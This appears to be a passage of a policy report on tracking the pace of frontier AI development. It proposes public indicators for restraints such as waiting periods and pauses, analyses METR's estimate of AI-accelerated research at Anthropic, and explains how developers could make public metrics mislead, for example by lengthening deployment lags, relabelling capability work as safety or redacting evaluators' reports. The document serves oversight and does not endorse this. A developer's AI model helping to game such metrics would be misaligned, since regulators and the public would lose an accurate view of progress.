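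Data-centre restrictions offer the best chance of a natural experiment. Many places vote on them, some votes are close, and planning records show what companies build afterwards. An analyst could compare towns where a restriction narrowly passed with towns where one narrowly failed, since chance may have decided the outcome. If builders moved from the first group to the second, the comparison would exaggerate the effect, but planning records in neighbouring areas would help to reveal such moves. The study could establish that local opposition reduces construction. Connecting the lost construction to a particular AI developer's pace would still require knowing which computers the developer had planned to use, and for what.

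## Which public indicators would show a restraint growing or failing?

Observers may not be able to prove what caused a change in the pace of development, but they can still record each restraint's trigger, the response to it and the pace afterwards. A restraint is passing the growth test if the response grows along with the trigger, and falling behind if the trigger grows but the response doesn't. In the table, a system card is the safety and test report that a developer publishes with a new model.

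| Proposed restraint | Trigger | Response | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a shared disaster | Danger ratings in system cards | Pledges in safety policies, and any conditions about rivals | Epoch's capability index, all leading developers |
| Company pauses after accidents | Incident databases | Length and scope of announced pauses | Time to the company's next flagship release |
| Government action after accidents | California's incident summaries | Laws and fines, set against lobbying disclosures | Releases delayed by a government check |
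| Waiting periods and training delays | System card for a new frontier model | Embedded evaluators' reports | Inside estimates of speed, such as METR's |
| Capability or risk ceilings | Perplexity scores and danger ratings | Announcements that a developer has stopped at a threshold | Epoch's capability index |
| Increasing difficulty of research | Research spending in securities filings | Index points gained per dollar of that spending | Epoch's capability index |
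| Nervous lenders | Cost of insuring suppliers' debt | Capital spending in securities filings | Epoch's data-centre records |
| Chip and power prices | Chip rental rates | Purchase commitments in securities filings | Epoch's data-centre records |
| Local limits on data centres | Ballot questions and state orders | Planned capacity on hold | Epoch's data-centre records |

Many of these indicators share a source:

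| Source | Updates | Reporting delay | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's capability index | After major releases | Days to weeks, plus the deployment lag | Omits models that companies keep in-house |
| Epoch's data-centre records | Irregular | Weeks to months | Show power, not what the chips are used for |
| METR's time horizons | Irregular | Weeks, plus the deployment lag | The newest models have outgrown the tasks |
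| System cards | With major models | None for released models, months for others | The developer chooses the tests |
| Anthropic's risk reports | February and August 2026 | Weeks or more | The public version omits evidence |
| Anthropic's automation index | Once, in September 2026 | Weeks | Measures who does the work, not how fast it goes |
| METR's inside study | Once, in November 2026 | One week | Covers one company, with heavy redactions |
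| OpenAI's perplexity scores | Once, in November 2026 | Unknown | Miss gains from reinforcement learning |
| Incident databases | Continuous | Days to months | Count disclosures, not accidents |
| California's incident summaries | Yearly from 2027 | Up to a year | Give anonymous totals |
| Securities filings | Quarterly | Six weeks to three months | Spending changes for many reasons |
| Lobbying disclosures | Quarterly | 20 days | Give the subject but not the side taken |
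| Debt-insurance and chip-rental prices | Daily to monthly | Little | Thin markets and unrelated shocks |
| Votes, orders and planning records | As they happen | Days to weeks | Companies plan more than they build |
| Release dates and announced pauses | As they happen | None for releases, weeks for some pauses | A late release need not mean late training |

Epoch was still updating its index and its data-centre records in September 2026. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the series is of little use for judging whether progress has sped up with the newest models.

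Securities filings and lobbying disclosures are the most dependable series because the law requires them. Incident databases rely on people to add entries, so an observer should check the date of the latest entry before taking a quiet month as a sign of fewer incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the state's yearly summaries begin in 2027. A federal law could interrupt this reporting. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as favouring common national standards for incident reporting.

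The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus fill nearly 100 pages, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). A company that lists every conceivable risk will mention pauses whether or not it expects any, so a change in the wording from one filing to the next is more informative than the mention itself.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

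Any restraint on capability has to keep up with recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has published more about this than its rivals have. The figures look wildly inconsistent:

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the earlier level |
| Company's estimate of research speed | August | Less than 2 times the speed without AI |
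| Work that Claude leads | August | 26% |
| Speed-up in the Opus 5.5 system card | September | At least 1.5 times |
| Speed-up in the Haiku 5.5 system card | Autumn | About 1.7 times |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | October | About 12 times |
| METR's estimate of growth in test scores | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that its code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. METR (2026) calculated what eight times as much code would mean for researchers. If code is of little use without other work, such as planning experiments, researchers shift their time to that work. Coding would then have to be at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and their overall output would be 2.75 times as high.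 If code can replace most other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and coding only has to be 4.2 times as fast.

Both cases fit a researcher who used to spend half of each day coding. In a simpler case between the two, the researcher divides time the same way throughout, and overall output rises by a factor of 8ˢ, where s is the share of time spent coding. The factor is 2.8 if s is a half but only 1.7 if s is a quarter. Progress also depends on computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply, so the company should speed up by less than its researchers.

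Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express reports that the figure of 12 was double what employees using Claude Mythos 5 had said a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort in informal polls. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter test. A fourfold gain should mean that the company would be just as happy with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood doubted that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

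METR (2026) found that its controlled trial, which ought to be better than a poll, was getting harder to run. METR pays developers $50 an hour to do some tasks with AI and some without. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. The trial therefore misses the people and tasks that AI helps most, and its estimate of how much AI helps falls further below the truth as AI becomes more useful.

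Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how autonomously AI works on the company's AI R&D. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. The 26% is the share of work at that level, up from below 1% in February.

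The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time research used to take, and Claude now does that part instantly. If the remaining 74% takes as long as before, research is only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To reach 1.9 times, people would have to do the remaining work about 1.4 times as fast, which is plausible because AI helps with more than 90% of the company's research. The index can also jump when a small improvement moves many tasks from AL3 to AL4.

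### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's study used Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many test scores into one number. The researchers compared how fast the number rose before and after October 2025. They also saw data on training methods, computing power, staffing and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 people. According to Mowshowitz, their full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed material from it.

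The rise from 1.7 in the Haiku card to 1.9 in METR's study is not evidence that research sped up between the two publications. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also contains the figures from both system cards.

Anthropic's August estimate was lower partly because it covered only the speedup from AI, while METR's 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, though it had become less confident of this. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. This is still below 2, but the earlier period already included some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher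 figure.

METR also judged that the August report understated the acceleration, so the disagreement is about more than definitions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. After METR published, ETV Bharat reported a promise by Sam McCandlish that Anthropic would report its own analysis and say where it stood relative to the policy.

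The case for a real acceleration is fairly good. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so they were not just confirming a prior belief. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures, by testing which curves best predicted data not used to fit them. Epoch attributed that acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method can therefore bend a curve upward in the same way as AI that improves itself, and METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

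The size of the speedup is much less certain. METR judges that progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. Its index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of METR's report, includes a warning that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. METR's own staff disagreed about the evidence.

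### Could perplexity become a common measure?

Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI published its perplexity scores, it called on other developers to do the same. A shared series would be useful because perplexity scores do not top out at 100%, and developers can measure perplexity before a model is ready for customers.

But the scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and the same units. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. Suppose model A has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 characters, and model B has 0.90 with tokens that average 4.6. A looks better per token, but B is slightly better per character, with a score of 0.196 compared with 0.200 for A.

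The size of an improvement also depends on how much of the text is impossible to predict. If a model's score falls from 0.76 to 0.70 and the lowest possible score is 0.50, the model has removed 23% of its avoidable error. If the lowest possible score is 0.65, it has removed 55%. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so equal drops in score may not represent equal progress.

Training on text that resembles the test would lower a model's perplexity without making it more capable in general. An outside body could prevent this by keeping a secret sample and testing every developer's models on it. Even then, perplexity wouldn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so it can't be the only measure of pace.

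### False slowdowns and flattering numbers

Public scores can rise more slowly while development continues at the same speed. Suppose a developer's best in-house model gains 10 index points a year, and over one year the company lengthens its deployment lag from one month to four. Outsiders see only nine months of progress that year, a gain of 7.5 points, which looks like a 25% slowdown. A constant lag would not have this effect, because it delays every gain equally. To judge the pace of development from public scores, an observer therefore has to know whether the lag is changing.

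Tests that models have nearly mastered produce the same illusion. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, so it can gain at most another 24 points. The rise from 26% to 76% multiplied the odds of success by nine. Another ninefold increase would bring the score to about 97%, but a chart of percentages would show that gain as less than half as large as the first.

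Replacing an old test creates a break in the series, so observers should compare only scores from the same version. *METR Time Horizons* describes how the estimated doubling time became much shorter than the earlier seven months when METR added longer tasks to its time-horizon tests and removed flawed ones.

Companies can also influence the numbers through the categories they choose. Business Today reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research during one week in July, and 12% of the portion that AI systems used for research. Both figures are legitimate, but a company under pressure to show more safety work could publish the larger one or relabel some capability research as safety. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky.

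A company can have incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its work. If it is about to sell shares, it may want its AI to look extremely productive, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic published its unaudited code figures days after filing to go public. The same company may want the speedup to look small if a large one would trigger duties under its safety policy. Figures that outsiders collect are harder for companies to influence. For example, METR has examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, though companies can still choose when to announce what their models find.

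### A reading for the first half of 2027

Anthropic's waiting period is a useful test case, because its policy is public and METR's estimate provides a starting value of 1.9. The first step is to work out how far a new estimate would have to move before chance became an unlikely explanation. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of METR's estimate is roughly

(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5)/3.92 ≈ 0.16

If a second estimate were equally precise and independent, it would have to differ from the first by 1.96 × √2 × 0.16, or about 0.44. That is a factor of about 1.55, so the new value would have to be below 1.2 or above 2.9.

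| Evidence from January to June 2027 | Strengthening | Failing | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier models at Anthropic | Two or more | Two or more | None or one |
| Wait before using them for research | Evaluators confirm that the second wait was longer | Anthropic skips or shortens a wait | Only the company's word |
| Growth compared with the rate before October 2025 | Below 1.2 | Above 2.9 | Between 1.2 and 2.9, or no new estimate |

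The rows may point to different conclusions. If evaluators confirm longer waits and growth still reaches 3, Anthropic has kept its promise, but AI has sped up research by more than the waits slowed it. If growth falls below 1.2 with no change in the waits, something else probably caused the fall. Anthropic's annual report, due by the end of March, and its first-quarter report, due in mid-May, should help by showing whether it spent less on computing for research.

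The indicators also need to track rivals' progress. If Anthropic slows while OpenAI and Google gain more points on Epoch's index than they did in the previous six months, the restraint has slowed one company, but the race may be as fast as before.

Measurements of pace will most likely be inconclusive, since a 14-day wait would barely change the estimate and even a 75-day wait might change it only enough to be on the edge of detectable. The length of the wait is therefore the better early indicator, provided that someone other than Anthropic confirms it.

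### Gaps that only auditors or the law can fill

Anthropic has agreed to give some outsiders the access they would need. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. These terms are much better than those of the November study, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public.

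Besides the dates needed to check a waiting period, auditors could record when customers first get each model, which would reveal the deployment lag. They could also check how much computing power goes to research, which runs a company has really paused, and how in-house models score on a fixed set of tests.

When access is voluntary, outside evaluators can't examine companies that refuse it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for a study of the risk from AI agents inside companies, but each could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR takes no payment for this work but depends on companies for access. *Featured Research* on METR's site shows that its assessments appear at irregular intervals. A legal duty to report every quarter would cover all frontier developers and stop a company from choosing a favourable moment to report.

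Such a duty would need to cover models that a company only uses internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* criticizes Anthropic for having no binding provisions on internal use in its legal compliance framework. Legal duties should also cover accidents that harm no one outside the company, because only the company is in a position to report them.

McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap applies much more to the causes of a speed-up than to its size. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish only each developer's growth rate, its margin of error and the dates of any pauses. Anthropic has allowed METR to publish a growth rate, but no other developer has released a comparable figure from an outside review.
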